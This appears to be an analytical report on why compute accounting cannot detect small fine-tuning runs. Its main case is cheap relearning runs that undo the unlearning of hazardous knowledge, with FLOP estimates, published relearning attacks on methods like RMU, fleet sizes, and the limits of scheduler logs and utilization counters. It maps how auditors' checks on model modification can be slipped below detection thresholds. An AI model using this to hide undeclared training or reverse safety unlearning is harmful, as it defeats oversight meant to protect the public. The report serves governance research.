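# Why small fine-tuning runs escape detection by compute accounting

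## Compute accounting and the runs it was designed to find

Compute accounting measures how much computing a set of AI chips has done and compares the total with the work that was declared. Researchers in AI governance developed the idea mainly to oversee very large training runs, which use tens of thousands of chips for months. But small runs can matter too. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it has removed some dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. A few hours of further training may restore that knowledge, using only a handful of the hundreds of thousands of chips the developer may own.

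### Training, fine-tuning and unlearning

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training repeatedly runs text through the model, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A run's size is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP is an amount of work, not to be confused with FLOP per second, which is a speed. The work happens on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's H100 GPU. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Training runs tend to achieve a third to a half of that, so an accelerator-hour on an H100 comes to between 1 and 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

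Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small amount of data. Developers routinely do it to make a model follow instructions, write in a house style or handle legal documents. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI, places fine-tuning in an "enhancement" stage between the original training and deployment.

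Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. A block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might add to it the product of two thin blocks, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the original. The accelerator still has to run the whole model, so the amount of computation falls much less than the number of trained weights. LoRA mainly saves memory, which is why a run can fit on so few accelerators.

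An unlearning run is a fine-tuning run meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model. The developer typically trains the model to do badly on the unwanted subject while still doing well on everything else. A relearning run is a fine-tuning run that restores what an unlearning run removed. The running example here is a relearning run that uses about 3 accelerator-hours at a company with 100,000 accelerators. Together, those accelerators supply 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day, or 3 accelerator-hours in about a tenth of a second.

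### Why the history of a model matters

An auditor checking a claim of knowledge removal will start by questioning the model. That's sensible, but it tests only one copy of the weights on one day. The model may also give wrong or evasive answers while it still has the knowledge, for example because the developer trained it to refuse the subject or put a filter in front of it. So the auditor also wants evidence that the developer carried out the declared unlearning run on this model and in the way it described.

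The auditor also needs to know that no later run reversed the removal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, makes a closely related point about why testing public AI products falls short. People may want to know a model's training history as well as its behaviour. For example, if a model is open to misuse, they may want to know whether someone fine-tuned its safeguards away or the safeguards were never good enough.

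Proving that an unlearning run happened takes very different evidence from proving that no relearning run followed. A developer who carried out the unlearning run has every reason to help prove it, and can hand over the code, the data and the weights from before and after. Showing that nobody carried out a relearning run means accounting for everything else the company's accelerators did from that day on. (Even a perfect account would leave a gap, because a developer who kept the old weights can go back to them without any training.) Compute accounting seems like the natural tool for ruling out a later run, because it is meant to cover all the work on all the chips.

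### Two meanings of "compute accounting"

The term has had two senses, and only one of them contains that promise.

In its older sense, compute accounting means estimating how much compute a project or customer used. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues (2020) wrote that AI developers had no standard way to measure their compute use, so even honest reports were hard to compare. They recommended that one or more laboratories try a "comprehensive" accounting of a single project, and listed obstacles such as mixed-precision arithmetic and the reuse of already trained models. They did not recommend such accounting everywhere, because it costs money and they weren't sure how to judge its success.

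Two years later, Jackson, Elmgren, Feldgoise and colleagues (2022) found in *Compute Accounting Principles Can Help Reduce AI Risks* that the field still had no accepted standard. Many large companies had built their own systems for logging compute by project, and the big cloud providers gave customers tools to track spending, but the results couldn't be combined across firms, or in some cases across divisions of one firm. They compared this with financial accounting, where a company can use several banks and still consolidate everything into one set of books.

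Heim and colleagues then gave the definition that later work cites: measurements and techniques for estimating the compute a customer consumes by running one or more workloads on a particular cluster. (A workload is any computing task, a cluster a group of linked machines.) They distinguish a theoretical estimate, which starts from the hardware a customer has rented and for how long, from an empirical one, which starts from readings such as how busy each accelerator was. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a set of proposals for enforcing American export controls, turns the definition into an audit. For each customer the cloud provider works out

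compute in FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators,

where utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reached. If nobody measured utilization, the provider can put in a default value. It then adds up the customer's jobs, compares the sum with the accelerator-hours on the bill, and reports twice a year.

Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total compute is an upper bound on any single workload, even one that nobody has identified. If the estimated total for the quarter falls below the legal threshold, no run above the threshold took place. The same bound can't rule out a small run, because a total of 200 million accelerator-hours could easily include a run of 3 accelerator-hours.

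In its newer sense, "compute accounting" means reconciling total compute with its declared uses. Baker and colleagues use the term for measuring the total and then checking that declared uses explain a high fraction of it. They note that earlier authors used it for a single estimate, while they aim to compare "sources of compute" with "uses of compute". If the unexplained remainder is small enough, it cannot contain a large undeclared run.

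Earlier work had partly anticipated compute accounting. Brundage and colleagues imagined an auditor who notices that an organisation has more computing power than it reported using on a project, and so uncovers unreported activity. Heim and colleagues describe a provider checking a developer's reported compute use against the provider's own records. But Baker and colleagues built their approach around this kind of comparison, and their version is the one relevant to a relearning run.

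*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) uses the phrase in a third, narrower sense, to mean deciding what a developer should count when it works out whether a project crosses a legal threshold. One of its principles excludes activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society, and another excludes the compute behind existing open resources. An unlearning run would presumably not count, and a developer who fine-tunes someone else's open model starts counting at zero. These exclusions are reasonable for deciding which projects are big, but they would be poorly suited to finding out everything that was done to a model.

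### Four things to verify

Baker and colleagues write about agreements between states, in which a "Prover" claims to follow the rules and a "Verifier" checks that claim. They divide the Verifier's job into four subgoals, two for declared uses of compute and two for undeclared uses. The table lists each subgoal and what it would mean for a claim of knowledge removal.

| Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | Counterpart in a claim of knowledge removal |
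|---|---|
| 1.A: the Prover did what it declared | The unlearning run took place as described |
| 1.B: the declared models, data and code have the required properties | The resulting model lacks the knowledge |
| 2.A: no undeclared large-scale use of known clusters | No relearning run on the developer's known accelerators |
| 2.B: no undeclared large-scale clusters | No relearning run on hardware the auditor doesn't know about |

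The division is logically sound, because if every declared use is compliant and there are no undeclared uses, then every use is compliant. Compute accounting is the tool for 2.A. The problem for knowledge removal is that the word "large-scale" appears in the left-hand column but not in the right-hand column.

Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as the amount of computation that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over multiple months. On a minimal reading, such as 2,000 accelerators running for two months, the threshold is 2.9 million accelerator-hours, about a million times the compute used in the example relearning run. All 100,000 accelerators in the example cluster could spend a full day on undeclared work without reaching it.

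They exclude small uses of compute for two reasons. First, a hundred high-end gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 H100s, so a rule that covered tens of AI chips would require tracking who buys gaming cards. Second, detecting small violations would require more precise methods, because verification tends to rely on random samples and approximate measurements, which may not separate a small violation from statistical noise. They acknowledge that their scope includes a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data but may not include one covering all of it, because breaking that rule could take very little compute.

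### Why everyone was looking for large runs

Related proposals also focus on large-scale computation. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, want chip owners to be able to show that nobody is using their hardware for unreported large-scale training. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing a second processor in with each AI chip so that a developer could prove, for example, that it trained a model with less than a given total of FLOP. Heim and colleagues use scale as a first filter that lets a provider ignore the vast majority of workloads.

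LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives a good argument for thresholds. Training compute can stand in for a model's capabilities, so a threshold picks out the models that deserve a closer look. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization. Those inputs multiply out to about 1.6 × 10²⁶, so about 38,000 H100s would be enough. On either figure, the run takes on the order of 100 million accelerator-hours, which an auditor could notice even with a lot of measurement error.

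The argument for compute accounting weakens once a capable model exists. Most of what the model can do comes from the compute used in its original training, and fine-tuning only adjusts the result, so the size of a fine-tuning run is a poor guide to how much it changed the model. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* similarly concedes that some of the most worrying misuses, including weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute.

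### The records, and who holds them

Three kinds of record could in principle be relevant to a small run. The entries on utilization and bills describe a developer that rents its accelerators. They draw on Heim and colleagues, who surveyed providers' privacy policies and interviewed companies in the industry.

| Record | What it holds | Who keeps it | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization records | How busy each accelerator was | The cluster's operator; some providers collect them, others could | The operator; the customer's software also affects the readings |
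| Bills | Hardware requested and hours of use | The cloud provider | The provider; a customer would find it very hard or impossible |
| Declarations | The developer's own account of a run | The developer, and whoever receives the declaration | The developer, who writes it |

When a developer rents compute, an auditor can check its records against those of a second company, which has its own reasons to keep accurate books. A developer that runs its own data centre is both operator and customer, so this outside check disappears and every record in the table comes from the party under audit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that most of its own proposals rely to some degree on documents that a chip owner could falsify. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes meters built into the chip that count clock cycles or some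 other sign of activity, but these would require new hardware features.

Accurate records also have limits. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that frontier companies probably track their compute meticulously because it is expensive and they have to plan months ahead, but that sorting it by purpose is hard. Cloud providers typically cannot, by design, inspect a customer's code or data, so a bill can accurately record a run's compute time without showing what the run taught a model.

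Falsified logs need their own remedies, but even honest, intact logs contain measurement error, and an auditor cannot reliably detect a run smaller than that error. The detection limit of these records is the smallest run that can be distinguished from measurement error at stated rates of missed runs and false alarms.

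## How much compute unlearning and relearning take

The size of a fine-tuning run depends mainly on how many weights the model has and how much text passes through it. Developers count text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and 10 million tokens make about 7.5 million words of English. The standard estimate is

compute in FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where "parameters" is the usual name for the number of weights. If a run goes through the same text five times, the text counts five times.

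### Where the 6 comes from

As a token passes through the model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 FLOP per weight.

Training then works backwards from the error, with two more calculations in every layer. One finds how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which is used to calculate the correction for the layer before it. The other finds how the error would change if each weight changed, which determines how to adjust that weight. Both are matrix multiplications as large as the one in the forward pass, so each adds 2 FLOP per weight, for a total of 6.

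The estimate leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares the tokens of a passage with each other. Attention adds about 1% for a 70-billion-parameter model reading passages of 512 tokens, but with passages of 100,000 tokens it can take as much compute as everything else combined. Many training programs also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass, which raises the 6 in the estimate to 8.

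LoRA takes somewhat less compute than ordinary fine-tuning because it doesn't calculate how to adjust the original weights. It still has to carry the error back through them to reach the added weights in earlier layers, so each token takes 4 FLOP per original weight and 6 per added weight. For the 4,096-by-4,096 block described earlier, ordinary fine-tuning takes about 101 million FLOP per token. LoRA takes 67 million for the original weights and under 1 million for the added ones, about a third less in total.

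The example run passes 10 million tokens through a model with 70 billion parameters:

6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak, the run takes 10,500 seconds on one accelerator, or 2.9 accelerator-hours. Eight accelerators could finish it in 22 minutes. With LoRA, the total would be about 1.9 accelerator-hours. The run uses about 24 million times less compute than the 10²⁶ operations at which the revoked American order required a report.

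The speed is the least certain number here. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that original training and ordinary fine-tuning reach 15% to 35% of peak on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. At those rates, the example run would take 3.4 to 7.9 accelerator-hours. So 3 is on the low side, and 10 wouldn't be surprising, but a threefold difference wouldn't change the conclusions below.

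### What published runs cost

The best-known method for unlearning dangerous knowledge is probably RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. A model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that RMU trains the model to move the lists for unwanted text towards a fixed, usually random, target while leaving the lists for other text unchanged. In that paper, a close variant of RMU lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%, about what guessing among four answers would give. The model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%.

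*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested RMU and 11 other unlearning methods on models that included the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU runs used LoRA and 500 batches of four passages, with at most 512 tokens in each biology passage, for a total of about 1 million tokens of unwanted text. If RMU also processes an equal amount of ordinary text, the total is about 2 million tokens and 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.07 accelerator-hours.

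They also timed the runs, which gives a rare check on the formula. Each took 10 to 15 minutes on a machine with three A100s, an older NVIDIA chip with about a third of an H100's peak speed. If all three were in use throughout, that is equivalent to between 0.16 and 0.24 hours on an H100, roughly three times the estimate. A gap of this kind is unsurprising, since small batches leave a chip partly idle and loading a model takes time. (Their own analysis of each finished model took 2 to 3 hours on the same machine, about ten times as long as the unlearning.)

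They then tried to undo the unlearning with a small, fixed amount of training. They trained with LoRA on 50 documents about the removed subjects, going through them five times in batches of four. That takes about 63 steps, well below their cap of 500. At 512 tokens a document, the run would use 128,000 tokens and 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about 15 seconds on one H100. The RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Their other figures imply that unlearning had lowered its accuracy by 27 to 30 points, so the run restored nearly all of the loss. They tested only one setting, and point out that a stronger attack would recover more from every model.

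In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) showed that a relearning run can do more than teach the model the answers again, because it can also recover facts that are not in the fine-tuning data. They divided the unwanted facts into two groups chosen to reveal as little as possible about each other, and had the model unlearn both. They then fine-tuned it on the first group and tested it on the second. They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the second group after this fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in original training, the recovery rate was above 88% with every unlearning method they tried.

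The recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model that only guesses still gets a quarter of the answers right. If the original model scores 65%, an 88% recovery rate means a score of 57%, which is 80% of the way from guessing to the original score. Even so, most of the facts left out of the retraining text came back, so they must still have been in the weights. Retraining still recovered most of the unwanted facts when Deeb and Roger strengthened the unlearning until accuracy on the knowledge they wanted to keep had dropped to 25%.

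Xiao, Xu and colleagues (*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, 2026) followed the same procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, with 144 biology questions and three short sentences per question. They trained on 80% of these for 100 rounds. At about 30 tokens a sentence, the attack uses 1 million tokens and 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or two minutes on one H100. It raised the score of a model unlearned with RMU from 26.7% to 49.8%, compared with 64.0% before unlearning.

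*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests a much longer attack against a different kind of safeguard, in which the developer filters dangerous text out of the original training data so that the model never learns the subject. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more steps and more distinct examples than in any of the earlier attacks the paper compares. For a model with 7 billion parameters, training on 300 million tokens takes 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 9 accelerator-hours.

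The table applies the factor of 6 to every run, although a more exact count would be about a third lower for the two LoRA runs. The last column gives the compute needed to pass the same amount of text through a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Accelerator-hours | Accelerator-hours at 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU unlearning, Ataee and Triantafillou | 8 billion | 2 million | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.07 | 0.6 |
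| Relearning, Ataee and Triantafillou | 8 billion | 0.13 million | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| Relearning, Xiao and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 million | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Longest attack, *Deep Ignorance* | 7 billion | 300 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9 | 88 |
| Example run | 70 billion | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The example run uses about ten times as much text as the attack by Xiao and colleagues and about 80 times as much as the one by Ataee and Triantafillou. If their results carry over to larger models, 3 accelerator-hours should be more than enough to undo ordinary unlearning. Unlearning takes just as little compute, so a record of total compute can't confirm that a declared unlearning run took place either.

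### Why relearning is so cheap

Original training takes so much compute because it uses so much text. A 70-billion-parameter model might be trained on 15 trillion tokens, 1.5 million times as many as in the example run. (The largest training runs are bigger still. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 120 million times as much as the example run.) Relearning needs little text because the knowledge is mostly still in the model, and the run only has to restore access to it.

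Xiao and colleagues have an explanation for why access comes back so fast. They looked at the lists of numbers inside the model and found the directions in which these lists vary most from one piece of text to another. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changes the model along those directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change. They derive an approximate rule for how much of the change in a given direction relearning has reversed after T steps:

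recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × T),

where c is a constant. Suppose that relearning reverses 90% of the change in a dominant direction within 10 steps. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same recovery takes 1,000 steps. The derivation treats the model as roughly linear, which is a strong simplification, but the measured pattern held for every unlearning method they checked, and with LoRA as well as full fine-tuning.

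Relearning is quick because the changes that unlearning makes are shared across many different texts, so training on almost any related text moves the model back toward its earlier state. The text need not be about the removed subject. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used RMU to lower a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 47.9%. Fine-tuning it only on ordinary text, of the kind it was meant to retain, brought the score back to 55.2%. A developer could therefore undo part of a removal by accident during routine fine-tuning.

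### How far resistant methods raise the price

The rule for recovery also suggests a defence, which is to change the model in directions that relearning reverses slowly. Xiao and colleagues' version, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), excludes the dominant directions before computing how to change the model, so unlearning has to use the others.

In its best combination with other techniques, MCU kept the biology score at 26.4% after the relearning attack, compared with 49.8% for plain RMU. The MMLU score fell only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.5%. Most of the improvement in the biology score came from CIR, an earlier technique that filters each training update in a similar way and had already lowered the score to 29.7%. Adding only MCU to RMU lowered the score after relearning by about one point. On the cybersecurity questions, a combination without MCU did slightly better than the best one with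 it.

The main problem for compute accounting is that the test was small. The attack that MCU withstood would take one H100 about two minutes. It trained on the same 350 or so sentences 100 times, and a developer could use far more text. Xiao and colleagues argue that changes in the minor directions are hard to reverse however long the attack lasts, because these changes concern details of individual texts, which average out across a batch. If they are right, relearning could take much more compute, but their experiments show only that it takes more than a very small amount.

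Chen and colleagues instead find the weights that matter much more for the unwanted subject than for anything else, and set them to zero. Fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to the signal that reaches it, so text that sends no signal to these weights can't change them. After this treatment, fine-tuning on ordinary text did not bring back the cybersecurity knowledge, and the score went from 42.9% to 41.7%. But the method also lowered MMLU from 78.8% to 66.8%, which would be hard to accept in a commercial model. They acknowledge that their argument weakens when the attacker has text on the removed subject, as the developer surely would.

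Filtering the original training data has the strongest evidence, because the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used much more text than attacks on other methods. Yet training a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens would take only 88 accelerator-hours.

Suppose some method raises the compute needed for the example run a hundredfold, to about 290 accelerator-hours. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, that equals 12 accelerators working for a day, or 0.012% of the day's compute. An auditor who could measure the day's compute to within 1%, which would be very good, would still have an error of 24,000 accelerator-hours. Relearning would have to take about 8,000 times its original compute to match that error.

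Probably no unlearning method could raise the compute needed for relearning 8,000-fold. Even a perfect removal would only leave the model as if it had never read anything on the subject, and the developer would then have to teach the subject from text. A billion tokens equals about 7,500 books of 100,000 words each, and training a 70-billion-parameter model on them once takes 290 accelerator-hours. By this rough calculation, the hundredfold rise already covers teaching a large subject from the beginning. An 8,000-fold rise would mean 80 billion tokens, probably far more than anyone has written about the kind of knowledge a regulator would want removed. The developer might need more compute if the model also lacked the neighbouring subjects, or if the first few attempts failed. Still, better unlearning makes relearning harder without raising its compute enough for an auditor to notice in a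 total.

### How much compute developers have

The example run uses about one part in 800,000 (1.2 × 10⁻⁶) of the compute the example cluster supplies in a day, and 3 × 10⁻⁹ of the 876 million accelerator-hours it supplies in a year.

Leading developers have far more compute than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity, owned or rented, that five of them were using at the end of 2025. Because developers use many kinds of chip, Epoch AI converts capacity to H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100, as *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

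| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Example run as a share of one day | As a share of one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
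| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The example cluster is therefore small by current standards. It is about the size of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at 103,000 H100-equivalents. Two years later the fleet was 17 times as large, so a run of fixed size took up a seventeenth as much of its capacity. All these fleets have probably grown since, and OpenAI has committed to spending about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025.

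The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI has to estimate from figures such as electrical power and spending. OpenAI's range spans 934,000 H100-equivalents, or 22 million accelerator-hours a day. An auditor with access to the company's records would know the size of the fleet much more precisely, but someone relying on public information could miss several million example runs a day.

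The example run is also tiny compared with a large developer's spending. It costs less than ten dollars at the price Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per accelerator-hour. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, according to a public filing that EconoTimes reported on in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

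An auditor might try to shrink the total by setting aside work with an obvious purpose, mainly serving (running finished models for users). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between serving and research and development. It estimates Anthropic's compute spending that year at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for serving, or about 60% and 40%, based on press reports of the company's projections.

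The final training runs that produce released models account for a small share of research and development spending. Denain and Wu estimate this share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies whose accounts became public when they listed their shares, the figures are 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). The rest goes to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that the company never releases. These are shares of money, and the shares of FLOP probably differ because experiments tend to use accelerators less efficiently.

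If the example cluster divides its time as OpenAI seems to, half goes to serving and a tenth of the other half goes to final training runs. That is 1.2 million accelerator-hours a day for serving, 120,000 for final training, and 1.08 million for all other research and development. Even if the auditor could identify every hour of serving and final training without error, the example run would be only one part in 370,000 of the remaining hours. Those hours are also the hardest to account for, because they include many other small jobs, as well as the failed runs, debugging and waiting time that Denain and Wu describe.

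## What cluster utilization records show

Companies that run large clusters already record what their accelerators do, mainly to schedule work and find broken hardware. An auditor could use the same records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that each data centre keep a registry of its chips' activities for a verifier to check. The closest existing record is the log of the cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns work to accelerators. Operators also collect readings from counters inside each accelerator, and developers calculate how efficiently their training runs use the hardware.

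### Scheduler logs

To use a shared cluster, a user submits a job, which consists of a program and a request for a number of accelerators. The job waits in a queue until enough accelerators are free, and the scheduler then reserves them until the job ends. Each job leaves an entry in the log. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of two clusters at a Shanghai AI Laboratory data centre called Acme, lists the main fields. They include the submission, start and end times, the final status, the accelerators and memory requested, and the working directory. Logs also identify the user. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) used group memberships to work out which department had submitted each job on a Princeton University cluster.

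A job that runs on 8 accelerators from 14:00 to 14:22 is recorded as 2.9 accelerator-hours, with almost no error, because the scheduler logs the start and end times rather than relying on samples. But that figure is the time reserved, which may be much more than the time used. On the Princeton cluster, jobs that never used their accelerators held 2.8% of the reserved time.

The operator runs the scheduler and decides how long to keep the log. Entries take up little space, and *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) draws on 11 months of data from two clusters at Meta. The log contains much less information about what each job was for. The Acme study sorted jobs into types, such as original training and evaluation, by the division that ran them and by labels such as the job's name. Users choose those names, and some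 jobs remained unclassified.

### Why a busy chip may do little arithmetic

A job's log entry doesn't show how hard its accelerators worked, so operators also read counters on the chips. The most common counter, which NVIDIA's tools display as "GPU utilization", measures the share of time the chip spent running any program or copying data. An A100 has 108 processing units called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. If a program keeps one SM busy for an hour and leaves the other 107 idle, GPU utilization can still read 100%. Sheinberg and colleagues demonstrated this problem by running an endless loop on different numbers of SMs. They relied instead on SM activity, a counter that averages over all the SMs and would read about 0.9% in this example.

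Even SM activity can be high when a chip does little arithmetic, because an SM counts as active while it waits for data. Suppose an H100 is running a language model for a single user. To produce each token, it has to read every weight from memory, and it does only 2 FLOP with each. It can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 1.7 trillion 16-bit (two-byte) weights, so it performs about 3.4 trillion FLOP per second. That is about 0.3% of its peak, although the chip is busy the whole time. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) also notes that GPU utilization may stay high while useful arithmetic drops when moving data is the bottleneck. Fine-tuning does far more arithmetic because the chip uses each weight it reads for many tokens at once.

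The two counters also give very different readings in practice. On the Acme clusters, median GPU utilization was 97% and 99%, but median SM activity was about 40%. If the example cluster had similar averages, switching from one counter to the other would change the apparent amount of work by about 1.4 million accelerator-hours a day.

Utilization readings are frequent enough to register a small run. Acme's operators took readings every 15 seconds. Sheinberg and colleagues took them every 100 milliseconds at Princeton, which they describe as the finest interval that NVIDIA's monitoring software supports. The example run would last about 22 minutes on eight accelerators, so each accelerator would produce 88 readings at Acme's rate and 13,200 at Princeton's. The run would not be visible in a daily average for the whole cluster, so an auditor would need the readings for each accelerator.

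Here too, the operator decides what to keep. The Princeton tool wrote 1.5 gigabytes a day for a server with four accelerators. At that rate, the example cluster would produce about 38 terabytes a day, or 14 petabytes a year. Sampling every 15 seconds would reduce this to around 90 terabytes a year, which a company of that size could easily store. But operators collect much of their detailed data to repair faults quickly, and have little reason to keep it afterwards. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that fetches tracing data from every accelerator in a training job every 5 to 20 seconds. The servers hold this data in memory only temporarily.

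### Model FLOP utilization

Developers who want to know how much useful arithmetic a training run achieves usually calculate its model FLOP utilization, or MFU:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP per second.

Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If each H100 handles 950 tokens per second, it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, for an MFU of 40%.

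MFU has to be calculated from the model's design and the speed of training, because no sensor measures it. The developer's training software can do this at every step, and the developer decides how long to keep the results with the run's other logs. A cluster's operator can't easily calculate MFU for thousands of jobs of different kinds, which is why Kokolis and colleagues left it out of their study.

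The result also depends on which operations the developer counts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the usual definition of MFU, which excludes recomputation done to save memory. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose training software reported an MFU of 26%, while counters on the 256 accelerators implied 34%. The software's formula had omitted recomputation, and including it raised the figure to 33%. An auditor who took 26% as a measure of all the arithmetic would have missed about a fifth of it.

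The choice of peak throughput matters even more. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports an MFU of 38.3% for a training benchmark on 256 H100s, calculated from the chip's 8-bit peak, which is twice its 16-bit peak. An auditor who multiplied that percentage by the 16-bit peak would count only half the work.

Even with consistent definitions, efficiency varies a lot between runs and between stages of one project. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model with 405 billion parameters, gives an MFU of 38% to 43%. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 21% for original training, 14% for training on long passages and 8% for an intermediate stage. A cloud provider that had no measurements and assumed 40% throughout would overstate the arithmetic in that intermediate stage fivefold. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, the MFU during original training was 21% when the run was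 steady, but 18% when the average included the slow periods after restarts. The difference is a seventh of the useful work, equivalent to about 340,000 accelerator-hours a day on the example cluster.

NVIDIA (2026) recently introduced Tensor Flop Utilization, which uses hardware counters to measure useful arithmetic across a whole cluster. This should reduce dependence on developers' formulas. It would still measure only the amount of arithmetic and not its purpose, and distinguishing training from other work with such readings is difficult.

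### How much time large clusters lose

Accelerators spend some of their time without a job. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* distinguishes availability, how often the hardware is healthy and ready for work, from occupancy, the share of that available time taken up by jobs. Kokolis and colleagues report average utilization of 83% and 85% for Meta's two research clusters, apparently meaning the share of accelerators assigned to jobs. At Acme, about 30% of accelerators were idle.

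Clusters also lose time while jobs are running. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators usually work in step, so one failure stops them all. The developer then restarts the run from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state, and repeats any steps completed after it was saved. Effective training time is the share of elapsed time that moves the training forward.

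During 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 accelerators, Meta had 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned, and spent just over 90% of the time on effective training. Training speed also varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the chips ran more slowly in the midday heat.

Operators have since become better at recovering from failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 97% effective time for a three-month run on 9,600 accelerators. Salpekar and colleagues report 95% to 97% for a repeated job on about 32,000 accelerators.

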